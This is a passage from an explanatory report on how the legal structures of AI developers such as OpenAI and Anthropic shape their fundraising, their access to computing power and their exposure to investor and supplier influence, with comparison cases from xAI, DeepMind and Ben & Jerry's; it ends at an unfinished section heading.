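Investors bought about $93.5 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, although the stock gives them almost no say in how the company is run. Most organisations with a public purpose raise far less. A charity cannot sell shares in itself, whereas a benefit corporation can sell them as freely as any other company. A foundation-owned company can also sell shares, as long as the foundation keeps the deciding votes.

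### What a charity can raise

American research charities depend mostly on donations and grants. Donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a PBC. However, they get no financial return, so the amount a charity can raise depends on its supporters' generosity rather than on what its work might earn.

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to design safer AI systems, started in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. That August, the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to a project led by Ai2, a Seattle non-profit that develops open AI models. Sums of this size can pay dozens of researchers, and a group that studies or tests other organisations' models may not need much more, but they would not pay for a model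 that could compete with the best from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A charity can also borrow, but lenders want steady income or valuable property as security, and universities and hospitals have both. A research group funded by grants usually has neither, and its computers are poor security because they lose value quickly.

Private foundations sometimes offer easier terms. American tax law lets them make programme-related investments, which are loans or share purchases with a mainly charitable aim, and count these towards the amount they must spend each year. Suppose a foundation lends $5 million at 1% interest to the Beacon Institute, the imaginary charity from an earlier section, when a bank would charge 8%. Beacon saves $350,000 a year in interest but still has to repay the $5 million. Foundations can also make these investments in a PBC if the money serves a charitable purpose.

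### OpenAI with and without a cap on returns

OpenAI's backers announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received about $137 million in cash donations. In 2019, its new commercial arm offered its first investors returns of up to 100 times their investment and said it expected to set lower limits for later investors.

Even a cap of 100 times the investment can put investors off, because venture funds rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. Suppose an investor thinks Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company, has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and a 99% chance of returning nothing. The average return is ten times the investment without a cap but only the sum invested with one, so the cap removes the financial reason to take the risk.

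OpenAI nevertheless raised a great deal of money while its caps were in force:

| When | Money raised or promised | Legal structure | Main condition on returns or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | About $137 million in cash donations | Charity | No financial return |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Commercial arm under the charity | Capped returns |
| 2023 | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft | The same | Capped returns |
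| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital | The same | Investors could reportedly reclaim their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, in a round led by SoftBank | The same | The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year |
| February 2026 | $110 billion from Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank | PBC under the Foundation | No cap |
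| November 2026 | At least $11 billion | The same | No cap |

The investors in the October 2024 round also wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. OpenAI had always intended later investors to have caps below 100 times their investment. At the agreed valuation of $157 billion, a cap of 100 times would have had no effect until OpenAI was worth nearly $16 trillion, but a lower cap would have taken effect sooner. Different caps for different investors would have been awkward for a company that hoped to list its shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, paid the last of its promised money in December 2025, after OpenAI had completed the restructuring.

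Investors got the cap on their returns removed, but OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. Four months after the restructuring, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $110 billion funding round at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon promised $50 billion, and NVIDIA and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. The round was about 800 times the total cash donations OpenAI had reported from its years as a charity.

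This suggests that large investors cared more about unlimited returns than about choosing the board. Other factors may also have attracted them, because OpenAI's business had grown a lot, and Amazon and NVIDIA had reasons to invest as suppliers. Microsoft alone had invested about $11 billion in earlier rounds under the cap, so the cap did not seem to make OpenAI impossible to fund. It seems to have been tolerable when OpenAI needed billions of dollars and to have become a serious obstacle when it needed tens of billions.

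When OpenAI changed its structure, its charity gave up the right to all profits above the caps in return for a fixed stake and a warrant. This will probably be a good exchange for the charity if OpenAI is moderately successful, and a poor one if OpenAI makes the vast profits that the caps were meant to deal with.

Since then, OpenAI has found it harder to get the price it wants, though it can still raise large sums. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a new private round in early November. Less than a week later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a report that the total had reached $15 billion. That was still less than OpenAI had sought in September, but neither article attributes the shortfall to its legal structure.

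### What new shares do to a foundation's stake

Suppose a company has 900 million shares, and a foundation owns 234 million of them, or 26%. The company then sells 100 million new shares to investors, which make up 10% of the new total of one billion. The foundation still owns 234 million shares, but its stake has fallen to 23.4%.

The foundation has not necessarily become poorer. If the shares were worth $1,000 each before the sale and investors pay that price, the foundation's stake is worth $234 billion both before and after, because it owns a smaller fraction of a company that has $100 billion more in cash.

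Share sales do not weaken a separate control share, such as OpenAI's Class N share. After ten sales of this size, the foundation would own only about 9% of the company but would still appoint the whole board. If its power came from its ordinary shares, it would not have had a majority even before the first sale.

The February 2026 round had a similar effect on the OpenAI Foundation. At the announced valuation, the new investors received about 13% of the enlarged company. That alone would reduce a 26% stake to about 22.6%, close to the 22.5% the Foundation held in late 2026. To avoid dilution, the Foundation would have had to buy 26% of the round for $28.6 billion, which would be very difficult for a charity whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock.

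Dilution does reduce the foundation's share of any loss caused by caution. If the foundation in the example delays a product and the company loses $10 billion in value, the foundation bears $2.6 billion of the loss with a 26% stake, but only $900 million with a 9% stake. Other shareholders bear the rest. A smaller stake may make it easier for the foundation to put safety first, but investors who expect this may offer less for the shares.

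### Profit, debt and shares in foundation-owned companies

Older foundation-owned companies usually grew by reinvesting the profit they didn't pay to the foundation. Suppose Lantern belongs to a foundation and makes a profit of $200 million a year. It pays the foundation $50 million and keeps $150 million. After five years it has $750 million to invest without having added any shareholders. If banks will also lend it three times its annual profit, it can raise another $600 million.

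A foundation-owned brewer or optics company with reliable sales can fund itself well from retained profits and bank loans. A new AI developer can't, because it has to buy computing power before it has any profit to keep, and banks would consider it a poor risk for the same reason. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than others, so they tend not to use all the debt available to them.

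A foundation-owned company can still sell shares. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its charter twice so that the brewer could issue more of them. Non-voting shares would let a company issue any number without weakening the foundation's control, and OpenAI has in effect taken this route. The founders of an AI company could do the same by writing a charter that protects the foundation's votes but sets no minimum for its share of the capital.

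### Did Anthropic's structure put investors off?

In May 2026, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. By then Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, and its trust could elect most of the board. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

Some observers expected stock market investors to be less receptive. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit against a public benefit could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that shareholders generally do not prefer the form because it gives the board more power at their expense. There was little precedent. The listed PBCs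 include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic.

Anthropic disclosed the structure openly in its prospectus. It warned buyers that their votes would generally make no difference, called its capital and governance arrangements "novel" on the cover, and directed readers to a separate group of governance risks.

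Buyers have little power to enforce the trust's rules either. Outside shareholders can sue under the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and stay above that level until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At Anthropic's size, that means tens of billions of dollars of stock. The threshold for suits over the balancing requirement is much lower.

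Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but set the final price at $83 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering before fees, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the other $1.9 billion. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, mostly its suppliers. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, although $12.5 billion of this replaced money that two of the suppliers had already agreed to provide. This and Mowshowitz's figure bring the total Anthropic has raised to roughly $258 billion. The shares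 closed their second day of trading at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

The structure did not prevent Anthropic from selling shares, but it may still have lowered the price. If buyers would have paid 5% more for the same company with ordinary voting rights, the price would have been about $87.15 a share, and Anthropic would have received roughly $6 billion more for the shares it sold. Nobody can observe that price, and strong demand for AI stocks could easily hide a discount of this size. The offering also doesn't show the separate effects of PBC status, the trust and the founders' control, because buyers had to accept all three together.

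Anthropic was also in an unusually strong position. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it could have waited if investors had demanded more votes. The student lender MPower, also a PBC, was too short of cash to wait. It gave two of its lenders control of the board within months of its failed share sale, so its legal form did not help it hold out for better terms.

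### Evidence from other companies

In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), a study of early investment in PBCs, Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon identified nearly 300 PBCs that had together raised more than $2.5 billion from venture investors between 2013 and 2019. The investors included conventional profit-seeking funds as well as funds with a social aim. This is good evidence that PBC status did not automatically rule out venture funding.

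The study is weaker evidence that PBC status does not make raising capital harder. It covers only companies that received funding, so it omits founders whom investors turned away and those who gave up the idea of a PBC because an investor objected. The sums were also small, averaging less than $9 million per company. Investors may have had little reason to object to the form, because they could expect to appoint directors as they would in an ordinary company. PBC status alone threatens an investor's influence much less than a trust that elects most of the board does.

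Many companies have sold shares that carry few votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have opposed these arrangements for years but have kept buying the shares, because many of the companies they most want to own use them.

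Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by an average of about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders can insist on extra votes more easily when investors already expect the company to do well, so the better companies may be more likely to have several classes. The difference therefore does not mean that taking votes away from investors raises returns.

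Ritter's figures also apply better to the founders' share at Anthropic than to its trust. In a typical company with several classes of stock, the founders who control the votes also own a lot of the stock, so they lose money with other shareholders if the price falls. Anthropic's founders are in that position, even after the gifts they have promised. Its trustees are meant to have no such stake, and investors have had only a few weeks of trading to decide how much that worries them.

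## How does each structure affect access to computing power?

Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

An AI developer can buy or rent computing power, borrow to pay for it, receive it as a gift, or win time on a public machine. Legal form affects access only indirectly, through what the developer can offer a supplier in return and which gifts and public programmes it can apply for.

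Suppose a cloud company has $50 million of computing power to rent out. The Beacon Institute, our imaginary charity, can pay in cash or promise to pay later, but its promise is worth little without a steady income. Lantern Research, our imaginary PBC, can also offer shares, so a supplier that expects Lantern to succeed may accept a greater risk of not being paid. A foundation-owned company can do the same, but Germany's proposed company with bound assets could not.

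Shares, which a charity cannot offer, can be worth far more to a supplier than its ordinary profit on a contract. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in loans that could convert into Anthropic stock. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon's convertible loans gave it a claim to shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price in November 2026.

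### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft gained extensive rights over OpenAI's work in 2019 in exchange for cloud computing. The two companies replaced that arrangement in October 2025, on terms reported by Fortune:

- Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion.
- OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI.
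- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, if that comes first.
- Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

OpenAI now buys computing power from several large suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts in November 2026, including about $300 billion with Oracle. It also counts $248 billion of Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Anthropic's share is its $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's is about $138 billion. Amazon is also an investor in both developers.

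These totals count some contracts at their maximum value, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. This makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI would have to pay if it wanted less computing power.

The OpenAI Foundation could use its Class N share to replace the company's whole board, but the new directors would still have to honour Microsoft's licence and pay for the Azure services.

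### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own Anthropic shares, sell it computing power and buy its models. Their contracts require Anthropic to spend a minimum amount however much capacity it uses. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel the part of the Microsoft contract that covers any undelivered capacity.

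| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Supplier's stake after the share offering | Further financing from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 13.4%, without votes | Up to $10 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.6%, without votes | Up to $15 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Includes non-voting stock bought alongside the offering | None reported |
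| Broadcom | Rent for chips, on five-year leases | About $1 billion of non-voting stock bought alongside the offering | Up to $42 billion, for the rent only |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can cancel from early 2027 | None reported | None reported |

Google's financing depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets and on conditions in some of its other computing contracts. Google originally offered $20 billion, but it has used half of that to buy stock alongside the share offering.

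Amazon will lend in steps of $5 billion as capacity reaches agreed milestones. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic, but Cape Fear Advisors, summarising Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as deliveries Amazon must make. If the second account is right, Amazon could delay its lending by delivering late. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. Amazon holds 14.6%, so it appears to have waived its cap, unless the contract measures ownership differently.

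Broadcom leases AI chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept notes (promises to pay later) in place of up to $42 billion of the rent. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the agreement's "breach period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes and repaid them after five years, it would pay about $1.56 billion at the lower rate or $1.90 billion at the higher one.

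The research group Epoch AI found that roughly $35 billion of debt was financing Google-designed chips (TPUs) for Anthropic's use. Broadcom has promised to support much of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. These arrangements let Anthropic use chips long before it could buy them from its profits, but they depend on lenders' confidence in its future revenue.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

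Published totals range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, because they come from different versions of the prospectus and include different contracts:

- $417 billion covers agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe the same sum as future computing and infrastructure leases.
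- $542 billion to $567 billion is Forlini's total after adding an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.
- $475 billion is the minimum for purchases from cloud companies counted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Chip leases raise that count to as much as $750 billion.
- $750 billion is also the total in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which uses an earlier draft and includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.
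- About $800 billion is Mowshowitz's figure for all computing commitments, from the first public prospectus.
- $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. It comes from the amended prospectus of 10 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Forlini dates the $417 billion of agreements to 31 December 2025, which seems to be a mistake. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started on that date. The first public prospectus left the overall total blank and listed overlapping categories, so adding them up would not give the total.

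Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion is the best of these, but not all of it is firmly committed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total, $895.4 billion, was for contracts that could be terminated or that depended on suppliers obtaining finance, sites or permits. Without those contracts, the earlier total falls to about $680 billion. However, the $900.9 billion excludes the estimate for TPU capacity from 2028, which could take the total above $1 trillion.

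The payments run until 2045, and $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its November share sales would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate.

### What can a supplier without votes influence?

Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic can make a cautious decision by its board more expensive, even though neither company can vote against it. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly. If the board delayed a new model for four months because of a safety concern, Anthropic would still owe them about $11 billion for that period.

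Anthropic's existing models would still earn money during the delay. But slower growth could make the company miss one of Google's revenue targets, and Google could then defer some of its financing even if it did not object to the delay.

Anthropic could currently afford a delay of that length because it has large cash reserves. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its spending around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. A developer with less cash might have to release the model to pay its bills.

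Suppliers can also affect how much computing power a developer gets, and when. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have competing AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. A late delivery could hold up a training run even if the supplier did not intend to influence Anthropic.

Anthropic has to pay higher prices for computing power when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic attributed most of its $567 million operating loss that quarter to this and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

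SpaceXAI has the clearest power to cut off Anthropic's supply, although it has no reported stake in the company. Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI, which develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole monthly computing bill in the third quarter. From early 2027, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would give up this capacity first because it is expensive, but much of the capacity that could replace it will arrive later.

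A developer can change supplier more easily if its software runs on several kinds of chip. Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. In its May funding announcement, it still called Amazon's cloud business its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

Anthropic now also leases chips directly and has other companies run data centres for it. This makes it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but ties it to landlords, power companies and Broadcom. Some of the power and data centre contracts last 20 years, compared with five for the Broadcom chip leases.

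Suppliers have reasons to be careful with such a large customer. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum makes up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract, and Broadcom would lose heavily if Anthropic could not pay its rent. Zinner also notes that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no say in whether a supplier uses those rights. It can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors, though the new directors would face the same bills and suppliers.

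### Public computers, donated hardware and cloud credits

Charities and small research groups can often get computing power without giving up shares, but in much smaller amounts. The table gives terms as of 2025. A GPU is the type of chip developers use for most AI work, and one GPU hour is the use of one GPU for an hour.

| Route | Amount | Who can receive it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
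| National AI Research Resource pilot (United States) | Varies by project | Universities, non-profits and public bodies; small companies that hold federal grants | Open research |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | Varies by call | British researchers, and smaller companies in some calls | A competitive application |
| AI Factories (EU) | Up to 5,000 or 50,000 GPU hours through the quicker routes | Start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies; scientists apply through separate calls | A base in the EU or another participating country |
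| Award from NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation | $152 million over five years | Ai2, a non-profit, and its university partners | Fully open models for scientific research |
| Microsoft cloud credits | $2,000 a year for non-profits; up to $150,000 for start-ups | Eligible non-profits; for the largest sums, start-ups with backing from partner investors | Use on Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI's researcher programme | Up to $1,000 of credits | Researchers whose proposals OpenAI accepts | Use on OpenAI's models |

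Legal form affects these programmes more directly than it affects commercial contracts. Beacon could apply to the American pilot as a non-profit, while Lantern would first need a federal grant. Lantern would do better in the EU's programme for companies if it had a European base. PBC status would not help it in either programme, because both treat a PBC as a company.

The amounts are useful for testing models or training small ones. An allocation of 50,000 GPU hours would run 1,000 chips for about two days. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU hour, it would be worth $150,000.

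Ai2's award is unusually large for a non-profit. The National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and NVIDIA committed $77 million, including some of its newest computers. NVIDIA receives no shares in return, but it benefits when more scientists learn to use its chips, and Ai2 may find it harder to switch to another manufacturer's chips later. The award requires Ai2 to publish open models, which it already did, but the same requirement could be a serious problem for a safety group that considered some of its results too dangerous to publish.

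Cloud companies give the largest credits to start-ups, presumably because a successful start-up will become a paying customer. A charity that spins off a company may therefore gain access to credits it could not get itself. But credits run out, and a group that has built its software around one company's cloud will then have to pay that company's prices or spend time moving its software elsewhere.

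### Evaluators and access to models

An organisation that tests other developers' models may need little computing power of its own, but it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The non-profit evaluator METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

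The following month, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, so an assessor can be independent of the developer it studies but financially connected to a rival.

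METR has published strong criticism of Anthropic, which gives it access. In its October 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The public version of the review omits some of the examples METR used as evidence. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and outside readers cannot check them. The right to publish a conclusion is less useful when the developer can keep some of the supporting evidence private. METR also depends on Anthropic continuing to grant access, whereas bank examiners have legal powers to demand information.

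## How far does each structure protect an organisation from its investors?

Investors, like suppliers, can attach conditions to what they provide, and they may also have votes and board seats. Each legal form blocks only some of the ways investors exert influence.

| Means of influence | How it works | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes | Charity status, because a charity has no shares; a foundation, trust or founder with the deciding votes |
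| Board seats | An investor's director helps to choose the chief executive and set the budget | Charity status; a foundation that appoints the whole board, as at OpenAI. A trust that appoints a majority can only outvote investors' directors |
| Veto rights | A contract or charter lets investors block new shares, new debt or a sale | No legal form does; the founders have to refuse to grant them |
| Conditions on the next payment | Investors pay in stages and can withhold the rest | No legal form does |
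| Convertible debt | A lender can turn its loan into shares | Charity status; elsewhere, terms that allow conversion only into non-voting shares |
| Employees' shares | Staff lose money if caution lowers the share price, and can threaten to leave | Charity status; Germany's proposed company with bound assets |
| Lawsuits over lost profit | Shareholders sue directors who put something else first | Charity status; for most decisions, the safe harbour for directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) |

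Public benefit corporation status alone protects an organisation only from investor lawsuits, and B Corp certification adds very little. Charity status gives the most protection, but a large donor can still attach conditions to a grant.

Suppose an investor promises Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from earlier sections, $100 million, half now and half when Lantern releases its next model. Lantern hires staff expecting the full amount. If its safety team then asks for four more months of tests, the second payment is delayed too, and the board has to find four months of wages elsewhere. The payment terms can therefore push the board towards an earlier release without the investor casting a vote. Weiss warns that venture funds could use staged payments in this way to make safety a lower priority for a company.

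Convertible debt can turn a lender into an owner. If Lantern has 10 million shares and owes $30 million that converts at $3 a share, the lender can take 10 million new shares and own half the company. Two lenders gained control of MPower, a PBC that makes student loans, through a deal that included a right to convert debt into shares.

Employees' shares may be the hardest to guard against, because a company that pays only salaries will struggle to hire. In the *Harvard Law Review*, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It raises the possibility that AI companies have been tackling the wrong problem by weakening shareholders. An article on LexBlog argues that PBC law, even if legislators tightened it, would miss steady commercial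 pressure that never leads to a formal decision.

### xAI gives up its benefit corporation status

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. It gave up that status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it.

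Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for straying from its own public purpose. He had filed this earlier suit in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew it in June, a month after xAI's change.

Only xAI's shareholders could have blocked the change, since neither its users nor the state attorney general had a vote. Nevada's statute broadly follows the model law that B Lab promoted, and appears to require the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares, including non-voting ones. Investors with more than a third of any class could therefore have blocked the change, but there is no public sign that any tried.

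Later that month xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The new investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but there is no public evidence that they asked for one. Musk controlled xAI and may have wanted the change himself.

### DeepMind asks for independence after the sale

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to protect the laboratory's purpose.

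Parmy Olson described the plan in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders and is common among charities. Google would have continued to fund DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that it did not use the technology for purposes such as weapons or surveillance. Managers told staff about the idea in 2017, and DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the separation. In April 2021 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

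Google has not explained its decision in detail, but it probably did not want to keep paying for the research while giving up control over how to use it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and could not easily have found another backer on that scale. It also had little to bargain with, because Google already owned all its shares. The founders could have threatened to resign, but the technology would have stayed with Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

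### Ben & Jerry's keeps an independent board

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's negotiated its protection before Unilever bought it in 2000. The fullest account of what followed is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

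Independent directors held nine of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board. They chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. Unilever appointed the other two directors, one of whom was the chief executive. The agreements with Unilever gave the board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. It also directed the company's charitable giving and could sue if Unilever broke the agreements.

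Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance, operations and anything else the agreements did not give to the board.

This arrangement lasted two decades without a public dispute. The board says that it objected to closing a factory in Vermont in 2008, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories and would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence. Its board had decided this over the objections of its parent company, Unilever. The chief executive also promised, without the board's approval, to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Several American states then sold their investments in Unilever, including $111 million of shares held by New York's pension fund.

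The manufacturer sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but he no longer needed a licence from them.

The board sued Unilever that July. In the settlement, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Unilever also dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield left during the dispute.

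Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the owner's two appointees on the board, though Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and their lawsuit was still pending in May.

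Ben & Jerry's independent directors had more protection than DeepMind ever obtained, and it seems to have given them real influence for 20 years. But they could not dismiss the chief executive or stop Unilever from transferring the Israeli business. Unless the court decides otherwise, they also could not stop a new owner from rewriting the rules for the directors' seats.

### Fried and Reiter's argument for removable guardians

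Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning to investors in AI companies. They are concerned with mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a public purpose. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The company raises money from people who want profit, but its mission will sometimes require it to sacrifice a lot of profit.
2. The guardians decide how much to sacrifice, directly or through the directors they appoint. They answer to nobody else.
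3. A benefit to humanity is too open-ended to serve as the basis for rewards, so financial incentives cannot keep the guardians to their task.
4. Guardians may therefore do too little, which is the usual criticism. They may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.
5. Both outcomes in that last case occurred at the only two companies whose investors could not remove the guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors made the Israeli sales permanent. OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman in 2023, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left.
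6. Investors should therefore have a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of them remove the guardians. The threat of removal should stop guardians from going too far.

They count only three companies that have both such guardians and investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the bodies that control those companies also want them to make money, and Bosch and Patagonia because those two have no outside investors of this kind.

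Guardians can also slow a company down even when they use their power properly. Fried told Gioino that managers and investors need the agreement of Anthropic's trust or its directors, which "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

The third premise seems right and is a serious problem. A foundation that owns a brewery can at least judge its performance by profits, but an AI company's trustees have no comparable measure of the harm they prevented.

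The evidence for the fifth premise is much weaker, because it consists of only two cases and neither is clear. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month, and investors were worried about rising commodity prices. In OpenAI's case, no one can observe how safe the company would have been if its board had left Altman in place.

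Both cases also fit the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever controlled the business, and OpenAI's failed because staff and investors could threaten to leave the board with very little to govern. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. Someone who wanted the mission to prevail in these disputes might give guardians more control over executives and money.

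### Can a removable guardian resist investors?

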